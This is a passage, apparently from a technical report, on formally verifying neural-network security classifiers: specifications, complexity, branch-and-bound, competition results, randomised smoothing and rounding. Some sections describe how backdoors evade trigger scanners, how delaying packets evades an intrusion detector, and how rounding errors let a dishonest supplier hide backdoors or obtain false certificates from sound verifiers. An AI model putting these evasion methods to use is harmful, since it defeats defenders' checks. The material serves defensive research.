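In words, a connection that otherwise looks like ordinary web traffic must count as malicious if it follows the previous one too quickly. A companion property keeps the other conditions but requires the answer "benign" when enough time has passed. Together they force the detector to use the timing, which is what distinguishes a flood from normal visits. (In the paper, the flood formula ends in "benign", although the text describes attack traffic. A verifier cannot detect a slip like that, because it has only the formula to work from.)

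Flood and colleagues trained a network of about 44,000 parameters on one public collection of traffic, to which they added artificial examples that broke the properties. Verifying all the properties then took about eight minutes. The network scored 0.91 and 0.95 on traffic from two other sources. Without the added examples, it scored 0.56 on both, and guessing would score about 0.5. They also trained a network to be locally robust and proved that it was, but it scored only 0.58 on traffic from another source.

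The proofs covered a much larger share of attack traffic than of harmless traffic. The pre-conditions of the proved attack properties matched 83% of the flood and similar traffic in the test data, and 57% of the password-guessing traffic. The pre-conditions for harmless traffic matched only 2.2% and 0.1% of it, so those proofs give almost no assurance about false alarms.

Computing time limits coverage too. Ten packets have 1,024 possible combinations of directions, and checking them all would take too long, so Flood and colleagues kept four common patterns that covered about 60% of the malicious training traffic. They also verified the harmless-traffic property on larger networks. Verification took 41 seconds for the smallest network and about five and a half hours for one with 2.8 million parameters, which was 65 times as large and took 480 times as long.

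Failed proofs can reveal weaknesses. In verifying a detector of database attacks, Flood and colleagues assumed the attacker could delay packets, pad them or switch on flags that have no effect. The verifier's counterexamples showed that delaying packets was by far the most effective way to evade the detector. Switching on flags never worked by itself.

### How hard the questions are

Some security questions are harder to settle than others, even for the same network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies several of these questions by difficulty, mainly for networks of ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

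| Question | Class | What the class means |
|---|---|---|
| Is the network monotone in a feature, or independent of it? | co-NP-complete | A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method always proves quickly that there is none |
| Does some trigger force a chosen answer on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Even with the right trigger in hand, confirming that it works on every input is a co-NP problem |
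| Can small errors in the stored parameters cause an unsafe output? | ∃ℝ-complete | The question is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers |

Local robustness is also co-NP-complete, so monotonicity and non-interference are no harder to verify by this measure. Existing verifiers can check both properties if a program first makes two copies of the network and sets the inputs that must agree equal to each other. Co-NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and particular networks can be much easier to verify, as the eight-minute proofs show.

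Exact non-interference is too strict for most trained models, because any feature that correlates with something in the training data will probably affect the output slightly. Wurm suggests comparing the ranges of outputs that two groups of inputs can produce, but the only upper bound he proves for that question is one level above co-NP. The stability property with a small c is a simpler compromise. It remains in co-NP by Wurm's general lemma, because a counterexample is still a pair of inputs.

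Backdoors are harder because the trigger is unknown. A patch of 3 by 3 grey pixels, each with 256 levels, can take about 5 × 10²¹ forms, and each verification run checks only one. Wurm proved that no method can always replace this search over triggers with a manageable number of robustness checks, unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is wrong. In practice, scanners search only for likely triggers, so they can miss a backdoor.

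Many scanners let the trigger's values vary continuously, which changes the property being checked. In Wurm's example, a value halfway between 0 and 1 makes a clean network look backdoored, although a real trigger could only use 0 or 1. This may explain why scanners sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. Wurm's definition also has a gap, because it requires the trigger to work on every input in the stated region. One backdoor that Nassiri and colleagues planted in a traffic classifier worked on 95.9% of malicious rows, so it might not count under this definition.

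Verifying a network against faults in its stored parameters is hard for a different reason. An ordinary verifier treats the parameters as fixed numbers. If faulty memory or an attacker can alter two of them, w₁ and w₂, a two-layer network may compute w₁ · w₂ · x, which multiplies unknowns together. The equations are then nonlinear, so the encodings that most complete verifiers rely on do not work. Verification remains this hard even for networks without ReLU units, which are easy to verify when their parameters are fixed, and even if each parameter can vary only slightly.

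Sound but incomplete methods can still produce proofs in some cases. Tumlin and colleagues allowed the parameters in one layer of a digit classifier to vary by 0.2% of their range, and proved that the answer stayed the same for 69 of 100 pictures, compared with 13 using an earlier method. Wurm leaves open how hard the question is when only one parameter is faulty.

### When the proved property is the wrong one

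A proof is of little use if the property does not match the threat. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four network intrusion detectors, at a false alarm rate of 1%, on known attacks with small changes and on attack families left out of the training data. Every model detected the altered attacks at a higher rate than the unseen families, by 24 percentage points for a random forest and 72 for a transformer. These results come from tests, but a proof of local robustness also covers only inputs close to known examples, so it does not show that a detector will catch new attack families.

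As with malicious files, numerical distance is a poor guide to what an attacker can do to network traffic. An attack with longer pauses between packets may do the same harm, yet its features can be far from the original's. Many detectors read statistical summaries of traffic, and Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications*, note that the usual attack methods alter these summaries without following the rules of real traffic. A certified distance can also be unrealistic. When Flood and colleagues applied an existing certification method to their flood detector, they got safe distances well above 1, although every valid feature lies between 0 and 1.

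Experts may also reject a verifier's counterexample. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens with pictures. In one case, a network read an altered 0 as a 6, and the altered picture did look like a 6. They checked 695 counterexamples for one digit network by hand and judged the network's answer reasonable in 79 of them (11%). For a network that classifies small photographs, they judged the answer reasonable in 35 of 615 (6%).

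One remedy is a looser property. A panel of nine other classifiers labels the original digit, and the network may give any label that at least three of them chose. This raised the number of digits proved robust from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000, so disputed counterexamples explain only a small part of the failures. The panel can also accept real mistakes. When it was applied directly to the counterexamples, it accepted 48 of the network's answers, and a manual check found 13 of them wrong.

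For malware, the equivalent check is to build the altered file and see whether it still works. Flood and colleagues instead had a person inspect each counterexample and rewrite the property if the traffic was impossible. For example, a model might class connections with a negative duration as malicious, but no connection can have one. Some properties needed more than 40 rounds. The method is reasonable as long as people exclude only impossible traffic. If they also exclude awkward but possible traffic, the final property describes what the model already does rather than what the defender needs.

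### Languages for writing specifications

Most verifiers read a basic format called VNN-LIB, in which mistakes are hard to spot. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness property for small pictures that could be stated in one line takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, because the file lists the limits for every pixel. Each input and each size of change needs its own file, so Robinette and colleagues had to produce 1,575 files. Cordeiro and colleagues also say that the format can refer to only one network at a time and that properties comparing two inputs need extra software.

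Newer languages let engineers state a property once, with named features, and apply it to a whole dataset. CAISAR can pass the same property to many verifiers and handle several networks together. Vehicle, which Flood and colleagues used, works with fewer verifiers, but it checks that the sizes of inputs and outputs match and can connect a proof about the network to a proof about the surrounding program.

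These languages also help with what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. An engineer thinks of a packet of 52 bytes, but the neural network receives a scaled number between 0 and 1. If someone converts the limits wrongly, the verifier may prove a statement about the wrong traffic. Writing the conversion into the specification makes such an error easier to find. Someone who knows the computer network must still judge whether 0.05 seconds is a sensible limit for the delay between packets.

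Two quick tests can reveal a poor property before anyone spends hours on a proof. Engineers can count how many recorded attacks meet the pre-condition, which would have shown that the high-confidence property for mining pages was empty. They can also make a few real changes, such as appending bytes to a malicious program, and check whether the resulting features still lie in the perturbation set.

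## Proving the property: bounds, case splitting and random sampling

A verifier calculates bounds on a network's output. If the worst bound satisfies the property, the property is proved. Otherwise, the verifier splits the set of inputs and calculates the bounds again. This is too slow for very large models, but randomised smoothing can give a statistical guarantee for them instead.

### A network small enough to check by hand

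This network has one input and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.2, for x between −1 and 1

Suppose an attacker can set x, a scaled feature, anywhere in that range, and the detector flags a file when y is positive. The property to prove is that y is positive for every x. It holds because y is 0.2 up to x = 0, rises to 0.7 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Nobody can draw such a graph for a network with thousands of inputs, so verifiers use methods that don't need one.

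The simplest method is interval bounds, which follows the range of each number through the network:

1. x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3.

The limit is valid but too low to prove the property. It combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.5, which requires x = 1. These can't both hold, but interval bounds don't account for the two units sharing the same x.

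A linear relaxation remembers it. It replaces each bent ReLU curve with straight lines above and below it, written in terms of x. ReLU(x − 0.5) never rises above the line that joins its two end points, which is 0.25x + 0.25. ReLU(x) never falls below the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Putting both into the formula gives

y ≥ αx − (0.25x + 0.25) + 0.2 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.05

With α = 0.25, the x terms cancel and y is at least −0.05. Other slopes give weaker bounds, such as −0.3 again for α = 0 and −0.8 for α = 1. Even the best bound is just below zero, so the verification is still inconclusive.

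It now splits the problem at x = 0.5, where the unit ReLU(x − 0.5) switches on. Even interval bounds are then enough:

- For x from −1 to 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at least 0, so y is at least 0.2.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, ReLU(x) is at least 0.5 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5, so y is again at least 0.2.

The two halves cover every x, so the property is proved. The split point matters. If the verifier had split at x = 0 and used interval bounds, the upper half would still have had a limit of −0.3 and needed another split.

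If the constant were −0.1 instead of 0.2, the property would be false, and splitting could not prove it. A verifier would need to find a counterexample, such as x = −1, where y is −0.1. Most tools look for one with an ordinary attack before they attempt a proof, because a successful attack disproves the property in seconds.

### From two units to thousands

Bound propagation means carrying such limits through a network layer by layer. Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice, but the errors build up with every layer. Linear relaxations take longer but lose less precision. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, adjusts the slopes of these relaxations by gradient ascent to make the limits as tight as possible. The α in its name comes from this step. Other tools carry geometric shapes through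 the network instead of lines. NNV, for example, represents a set of inputs as a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear limits on the weights. Tumlin and colleagues use the same representation for videos, networks of connected items and uncertain parameters.

Many units are linear over the whole perturbation set because their input stays positive or stays negative throughout it. Only units whose input can have either sign need a relaxation, and the verifier may have to split on them.

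Branch-and-bound organises the splitting. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Put the whole problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and calculate a lower limit on how comfortably the network meets the property.
3. If the limit is positive, that problem is finished.
4. If it is negative, choose a ReLU unit and create two new problems, one in which the unit's input is positive and one in which it is negative. Put both in the queue.
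5. When the queue is empty, the property is proved.

Once the sign of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function and the verifier can calculate its minimum exactly, so the method is complete. But it may take far too long. A network with 300 uncertain units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The method is useful because good bounds let the verifier settle most branches early.

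Verifiers can also split the range of an input, as in the example. This works well for a network with five inputs, but not for one that takes a small colour photograph with thousands of pixel values, because halving the range of every value just once would create too many cases to check.

Ren and colleagues let the verifier jump several splits ahead instead of recalculating the limit after each one. This works because each split usually raises the limit, so the limits along any branch form a nearly sorted list. The method cut the average time by 17 to 30% on 500 problems. The limit sometimes falls because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes after every split, and the new ones are occasionally worse. In four of the five networks tested, more than 97% of branches had no such drop, but in the fifth only 72% had none.

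### Reluplex and mixed-integer methods

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and others published in 2017, comes from research on logical solvers, but it ends up examining the same cases. It looks for a counterexample, here an x for which y is 0 or less. At first it treats the output of each ReLU unit as a free variable, subject only to some linear limits. It might try x = 0 with ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.2, which makes y equal to 0. Reluplex then corrects the unit's output to 0, its true value at this x, and y rises to 0.2. If such repairs keep failing, it splits the problem into two cases by the sign of the unit's input. In this example neither case contains a counterexample, which proves the property.

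Mixed-integer programming states the whole problem as a list of inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For the output b of the unit ReLU(x − 0.5), the list is

b ≥ 0, b ≥ x − 0.5, b ≤ 0.5δ, b ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − δ)

Here δ must be 0 or 1. The inequalities force b to be 0 if δ is 0, and x − 0.5 if δ is 1. A general-purpose solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. The highest possible value of b is then 0.25x + 0.25, the same line as in the relaxation above, so the solver's initial limit on y is also −0.05. It then tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately, which is the split at x = 0.5.

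These methods therefore differ mainly in how they compute bounds and how much information they reuse from finished branches. General solvers compute tight bounds slowly, while bound propagation computes looser bounds very quickly and can process thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor. Current tools use ideas from both. α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, records combinations of signs it has ruled out to avoid examining them again.

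Verification has become much faster on the aircraft networks that Katz and others used. Each network has 300 units and five inputs. The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, tools had at most 116 seconds for each of 186 properties, and three tools settled all of them.

### Reading a verifier's result

Suppose a classifier labels 94 of 100 test inputs correctly, and a verifier tries to prove local robustness for those 94:

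| Outcome | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer on the unaltered input | 6 |
| Property proved | 60 |
| Counterexample found | 20 |
| Time ran out | 14 |

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every permitted change. The 60 proved inputs count towards it, and the 20 refuted ones and the six initial mistakes do not. The other 14 were neither proved nor refuted, so robust accuracy lies between 60% and 74%. The lower figure, 60%, is the certified accuracy. Researchers sometimes divide by the correctly classified inputs alone, which gives 64% here, so two results are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

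More computing time can narrow the gap between 60% and 74%, but it will not reduce the uncertainty from testing only 100 inputs. The certified share for new inputs of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

A result may also give the share of properties "solved", which counts refutations as well as proofs, so a verifier can solve every property of a model that is not robust at all. On the competition's road-sign task in 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of the 45 properties, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any.

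### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compared seven tools on 16 regular tasks and nine additional ones. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular tasks and six additional ones. In both years the organisers ran the tools on rented computers of equal price. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150 points.

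The next table covers the regular tasks, which contained 2,699 properties in 2025 and 3,373 in 2026. Wrong answers include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but did not supply one in a valid form.

| Tool | Solved, 2025 | Wrong answers, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Wrong answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 95% | 0 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | – | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 78% | 0 | 79% | 0 |
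| NeuralSAT | 90% | 5 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 41% | 0 | 59% | 0 |
| CORA | 69% | 2 | 53% | 1 |
| nnenum | 59% | 0 | 41% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 53% | 55 | 17% | 2 |

The two years are not directly comparable, because the tasks changed and not every tool entered every task. The totals also depend heavily on one easy task, which accounted for 1,080 of the properties each year and used sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each.

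The counts of wrong answers for 2025 depend on how strictly counterexamples are checked. When Kaulen and colleagues accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by up to a millionth, to allow for rounding errors, SobolBox's count rose from 55 to 437 and NNV's from 0 to 19, while α,β-CROWN's stayed at 0. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples, so its "proofs" are confident guesses, as its author acknowledges.

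Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write the verifier Vibecheck over two months. In 2026, Vibecheck finished surprisingly close behind a tool that a research group had developed for years, and it gave no wrong answers on the regular tasks. A defender with an unusual type of model may soon find it practical to have a verifier written for it, although someone would still have to establish that the new verifier is sound.

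Results vary much more by task than the totals suggest. These are α,β-CROWN's results in 2026:

| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
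| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, networks trained for certification | not stated | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but its task had only 18 properties, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their properties remained unsolved. Transformers multiply computed values together, and the products are harder to bound than the output of a ReLU unit. Language models are also transformers, and even small ones have thousands of times as many parameters as the transformers in these tasks.

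ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties. This claim warrants caution because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless somebody produces a counterexample, and the designers of this task had already removed the pictures for which they could find one. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks.

For malware, verification now looks comparatively easy. Seven tools solved more than 97% of the properties. One of them, SuperSimple, solved 149 of the 150, although it is a deliberately basic program that searches for an attack, calculates linear bounds and never splits the problem into cases. A defender with a similar detector could therefore get most of the benefit without a sophisticated verifier. Across all regular tasks, however, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of that difference arose because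 the people who set some of the photograph tasks chose to leave out properties that simple linear bounds could prove.

Developers tune their tools for the competition, but an ordinary user would probably run them as supplied. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested verifiers from the user's point of view on 79 networks. Most tools handled only networks built from ReLU units. No tool was best on every problem, and tools often succeeded where others failed, so König and colleagues recommend running several. Access has since become easier. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run the competition's winning tool from MATLAB, a widely used engineering program, starting with its 2026 release.

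### Training a network to be easy to verify

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The small network above can also be written as

y = 0.7 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

This gives the same y as before for every x, but interval bounds are now exact. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so 0.5 − ReLU(x) lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the outer unit lies between 0 and 0.5, and y lies between 0.2 and 0.7. These bounds prove the property without a relaxation or a split because the network no longer subtracts one large number from another that rises with it.

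Training for verifiability steers a network towards such forms. The training program calculates bounds for each example as it goes, and penalises the network when the bounds allow a wrong answer. The method behind the competition's certified networks combines this penalty with ordinary adversarial training:

loss = (1 − κ) · loss under attack + κ · loss under the worst case that the interval bounds allow

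The first term measures how well the network performs against the strongest attack found, which may understate the danger. The second uses bounds that are too pessimistic. A larger κ makes proofs easier but usually lowers accuracy, because it rules out useful calculations for which interval bounds are poor.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks, each tested on 10,000 pictures with up to 1,000 seconds per proof. The upper end of the range in the last column counts every timeout as a success.

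| Pictures and largest change per pixel value | Network | Correct when unaltered | Certified | Timed out | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| 10 classes, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| 10 classes, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| 10 classes, 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
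| 200 classes, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
| 200 classes, 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

Ordinary networks label well over 90% of the ten-class pictures correctly, so protection against changes of 8 brightness steps, about 3% of the scale, lowers accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. A malware detector that lost so much accuracy would be useless. The loss is smaller on simpler data, where the detection rate of the spam-account detector that Chen and colleagues trained fell by only about five percentage points.

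Timeouts make it hard to compare the two networks trained for changes of 2 steps. The wide network's certified accuracy is nearly six points lower than the standard network's, but its true robust accuracy could be higher. A defender who needs a guarantee today should still choose the standard network, because a guarantee that nobody can establish in reasonable time has little practical use. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, using almost 35 days of computing.

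Timeouts were rarest in the networks trained for the largest changes. Stronger training makes the proofs faster and the network less accurate, probably because it leaves fewer units whose sign can vary. With fewer of these units, there are fewer cases to split.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It only needs the network's answers, so it works with any architecture and with far larger models. The defender replaces the original classifier with a new one that works as follows:

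1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy with the original network.
3. Answer with the commonest class.

Suppose that the network labels a noisy copy as Stop with probability p. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier answers Stop for every picture within a distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

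Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. As in the primate tests, distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in brightness, which runs from 0 to 1.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. In the worst case, the pictures labelled Stop all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. After a move of size r, the probability of Stop is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.99 to no less than 0.91, and the bound reaches one half at 1.16. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this bound in 2019, and also proved that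 no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

### What the certificate costs and how often it is wrong

The defender doesn't know p exactly, so they estimate it from a sample of copies and use a cautious lower limit, for instance one that is too high in at most one case in 1,000. Putting the observed share straight into the formula is a mistake. If 99 of 100 copies are labelled Stop, the lower limit is only about 0.91, which gives a radius of 0.67, whereas the observed share would give 1.16.

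Larger radii require many more copies. The next table assumes that every copy gets the same label, that σ is 0.5, and that the limit may fail in one case in 1,000.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Cohen and his co-authors classified 100,000 noisy copies of each large photograph, which took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. That is too slow for a moving car. The car's system could classify a few hundred copies and return no answer when the vote is close, but its certificates would then cover only smaller changes to the image.

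At this setting, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong because of an unlucky sample. An attacker cannot cause these errors as long as the defender draws fresh noise for each input. A service that issues a million certificates a day could still issue up to 1,000 wrong ones, so it would need a stricter limit.

The choice of σ is also a compromise, because more noise gives larger certificates but hides details that the classifier needs. Ordinary networks perform badly with any noise, so Cohen and his co-authors trained theirs on noisy pictures. For large photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified 49% of the test pictures as correct for changes of size 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others raised this to 71% without training anything new. They used two existing models, passing each noisy copy through an image generator that removes noise and then through a classifier.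 Methods that clean every copy several times have since added several percentage points, but they need correspondingly more computation.

Those figures are impressive for a problem with 1,000 classes, but the changes are small. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, alters each value by a third of a brightness step. Even the radius of 1.16 covers very little of a sticker, because it allows only two values to shift by 200 steps (0.78 on this scale).

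### Variants for patches and for files

A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so it needs a different kind of smoothing. In 2020, Levine and Feizi applied the voting idea they also used against poisoned data to pictures. Their classifier casts a separate vote based on each narrow vertical band of the picture, and the label with the most votes wins. A picture 32 pixels wide has 32 overlapping bands if each is 4 pixels wide and the bands wrap around from the right edge to the left. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. As with poisoned data, each affected vote can narrow the lead by two, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. If 26 bands give Stop and 6 give Yield, the lead is 20 and no patch of that width can change the answer, whatever its pattern or position.

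The method uses no randomness, so its guarantee is certain, and it needs only 32 classifications. Levine and Feizi certified about 58% of small photographs against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, and their classifier got about 84% right without an attack. *PatchCleanser*, which Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal published in 2022, covers parts of the picture with masks instead. At least one mask hides the whole patch, and the method compares the classifier's answers under different masks to find the one that the patch did not influence. It certified 62% of large photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, and it classified 84% of unaltered pictures correctly.

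These certificates suit road signs much better than certificates for faint noise do, but the defender has to state the number and size of patches in advance. An attacker may use more than one patch, as Eykholt and colleagues did when they put several stickers on their stop sign. In the example above, two patches 5 pixels wide can touch 16 of the 32 bands, and then even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

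Files raise a further problem, because an attacker can insert bytes and push all the later ones along. Adding noise to byte values makes little sense either, since byte 65 is not a slightly altered version of byte 64. *RS-Del*, by Zhuoqun Huang and others in 2023, deletes bytes at random instead. Suppose the defender deletes each byte with probability d, and the detector labels the shortened copies as malicious with probability p. If an attacker edits r bytes, there is a chance of dʳ that the deletions remove all of them, and the copy is then one that the original file could also have produced. The probability of "malicious" therefore falls by at most 1 − dʳ, and the answer is safe as long as

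r ≤ ln(1.5 − p) / ln(d)

With d = 0.995 and p = 0.99, this allows 134 inserted, deleted or replaced bytes. The detector works from only one byte in 200, yet the paper reports a certified accuracy of 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes to real programs, evidently because malware leaves traces throughout a file.

At that deletion rate, the limit cannot exceed 138 bytes even with p = 1, and padding can easily add thousands. The certificate is useful against small, precise edits, such as a few changed header fields. Monotonicity is a better defence against padding.

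### Choosing a method

The changes that an attacker can make should decide the method, and the size of the model comes next.

| Situation | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Few inputs, or a rule that must hold over a wide range | Branch-and-bound, splitting the inputs | Time grows very quickly with the number of inputs |
| Up to a few million parameters, with small limits on each feature | Training for verifiability, then branch-and-bound on the units | Lower accuracy; some properties time out |
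| A guarantee for every input while the system is running | Interval or linear bounds without splitting | Many true properties remain unproved |
| A large model, with small changes spread over the whole input | Randomised smoothing | Thousands of classifications per certificate; a small chance of error |
| One patch of known size | Votes among bands, or masks | No guarantee for extra or larger patches |
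| A few edited bytes in a file | Random deletion | No guarantee against padding |

Within the first two rows, working from the fastest method to the slowest saves time. An ordinary attack rules out the properties that are plainly false, and linear bounds prove the easy ones. Branch-and-bound then needs to run only on the remainder, and a second verifier only on whatever the first leaves unsolved. If the tools disagree, running the network on the counterexample shows which is right.

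When a model is too large for exact proof, some tools offer a sampling method that differs from randomised smoothing. Tumlin and colleagues describe a mode of NNV that runs the network on inputs drawn from the perturbation set and calculates a range that will contain the output for, say, 99% of further inputs drawn in the same way. This takes only as long as running the network on the samples, and they used it on large networks that mark out regions in lung X-rays. The guarantee is suitable for random disturbances such as sensor noise, but an attacker will look for an input in the remaining 1%. Randomised smoothing also uses samples, but its guarantee covers every input within the radius, including any that an attacker would choose.

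## Making sure the proof holds for the deployed system

A proof about a model can be correct and still not apply to the deployed system. The verifier works on a mathematical description of the model, while the deployed system is a program that rounds numbers, receives inputs through a sensor or file reader, and changes with every update.

### Rounding

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A neural network may add thousands of numbers for one output. *TAO* (2025) notes that deployed systems can give different results for the same input, partly because the order of these additions varies.

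Most verifiers ignore floating-point rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. Strictly speaking, even the proofs from α,β-CROWN, the competition winner, apply to an idealised model without rounding errors, not to the deployed one.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used a complete verifier on networks that recognise digits and small photographs. For some pictures that the verifier had declared robust, they found permitted alterations that changed the running network's answer because of rounding errors. These errors usually differed between the five ways they tested of running the same network on ordinary and graphics processors. The pictures had to lie almost exactly at the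 limit of what the verifier could prove, so an attacker would rarely meet one by chance.

The danger is greater when the attacker supplies the model. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed that rounding can make a complete verifier miss a backdoor in a model. A very small random change to the model's parameters defeats their attack, but they expect that others exist. Szász and colleagues (2025) planted behaviour that appears only in certain computing environments, for example at a particular numerical precision, and this misled every sound verifier they knew of.

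Murray tested whether a more cautious method would leave enough room for rounding errors. The method certifies a picture if

lead > L · ε

Here the lead is the gap between the top score and another class's score, L is the most this gap can change per unit of change in the input, and ε is the largest permitted change in the input. If Stop leads Yield by 0.9, L is 2.5 and ε is 0.3, the right side is 0.75, which is less than 0.9, so the picture passes. L is usually an overestimate, so the check is usually stricter than it needs to be.

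In practice, the slack was enough for three normally trained networks, on which Murray found no false certificates for real test pictures at the usual limits. Murray then tampered with the networks as a dishonest supplier might. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 pictures, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a network that classifies small photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued. Other researchers had formally verified this certifier, and it does its own calculations exactly, so the fault lay only in the assumption about how the network runs.

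The remedy is to add a term d to the right side, where d is the most that rounding could change the lead anywhere in the perturbation set. In the example, the picture still passes if d is below 0.15. With this term, the check rejected every known false certificate. The next table shows certified accuracy for honest models that use 32-bit numbers.

| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
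|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Particle physics | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| Small photographs | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

For the last column, Murray also ran a more precise 64-bit copy of each model to measure the actual rounding errors, which allows a smaller d. The penalty is small except for the photographs, where each input has many more values and the rounding errors are large compared with the changes being certified. The network's size does not explain the exception, because the 62-class network has the same hidden layers.

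With 64-bit numbers, the extra term doesn't reduce how many pictures the method certifies, but with 16-bit numbers the method certified none. That is a problem for defenders who use 16-bit models to save time and memory. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which can avoid this kind of rounding by using whole numbers.

Rounding can break properties besides local robustness. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. A proof that a malware score never falls as a count rises could fail in the same way.

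A defender who trains the model can reduce the risk by keeping the hardware, software versions and numerical precision fixed, and by not relying on proofs that succeed by only a small margin. For a model from an outside supplier, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic is not enough.

### Errors in the verifier

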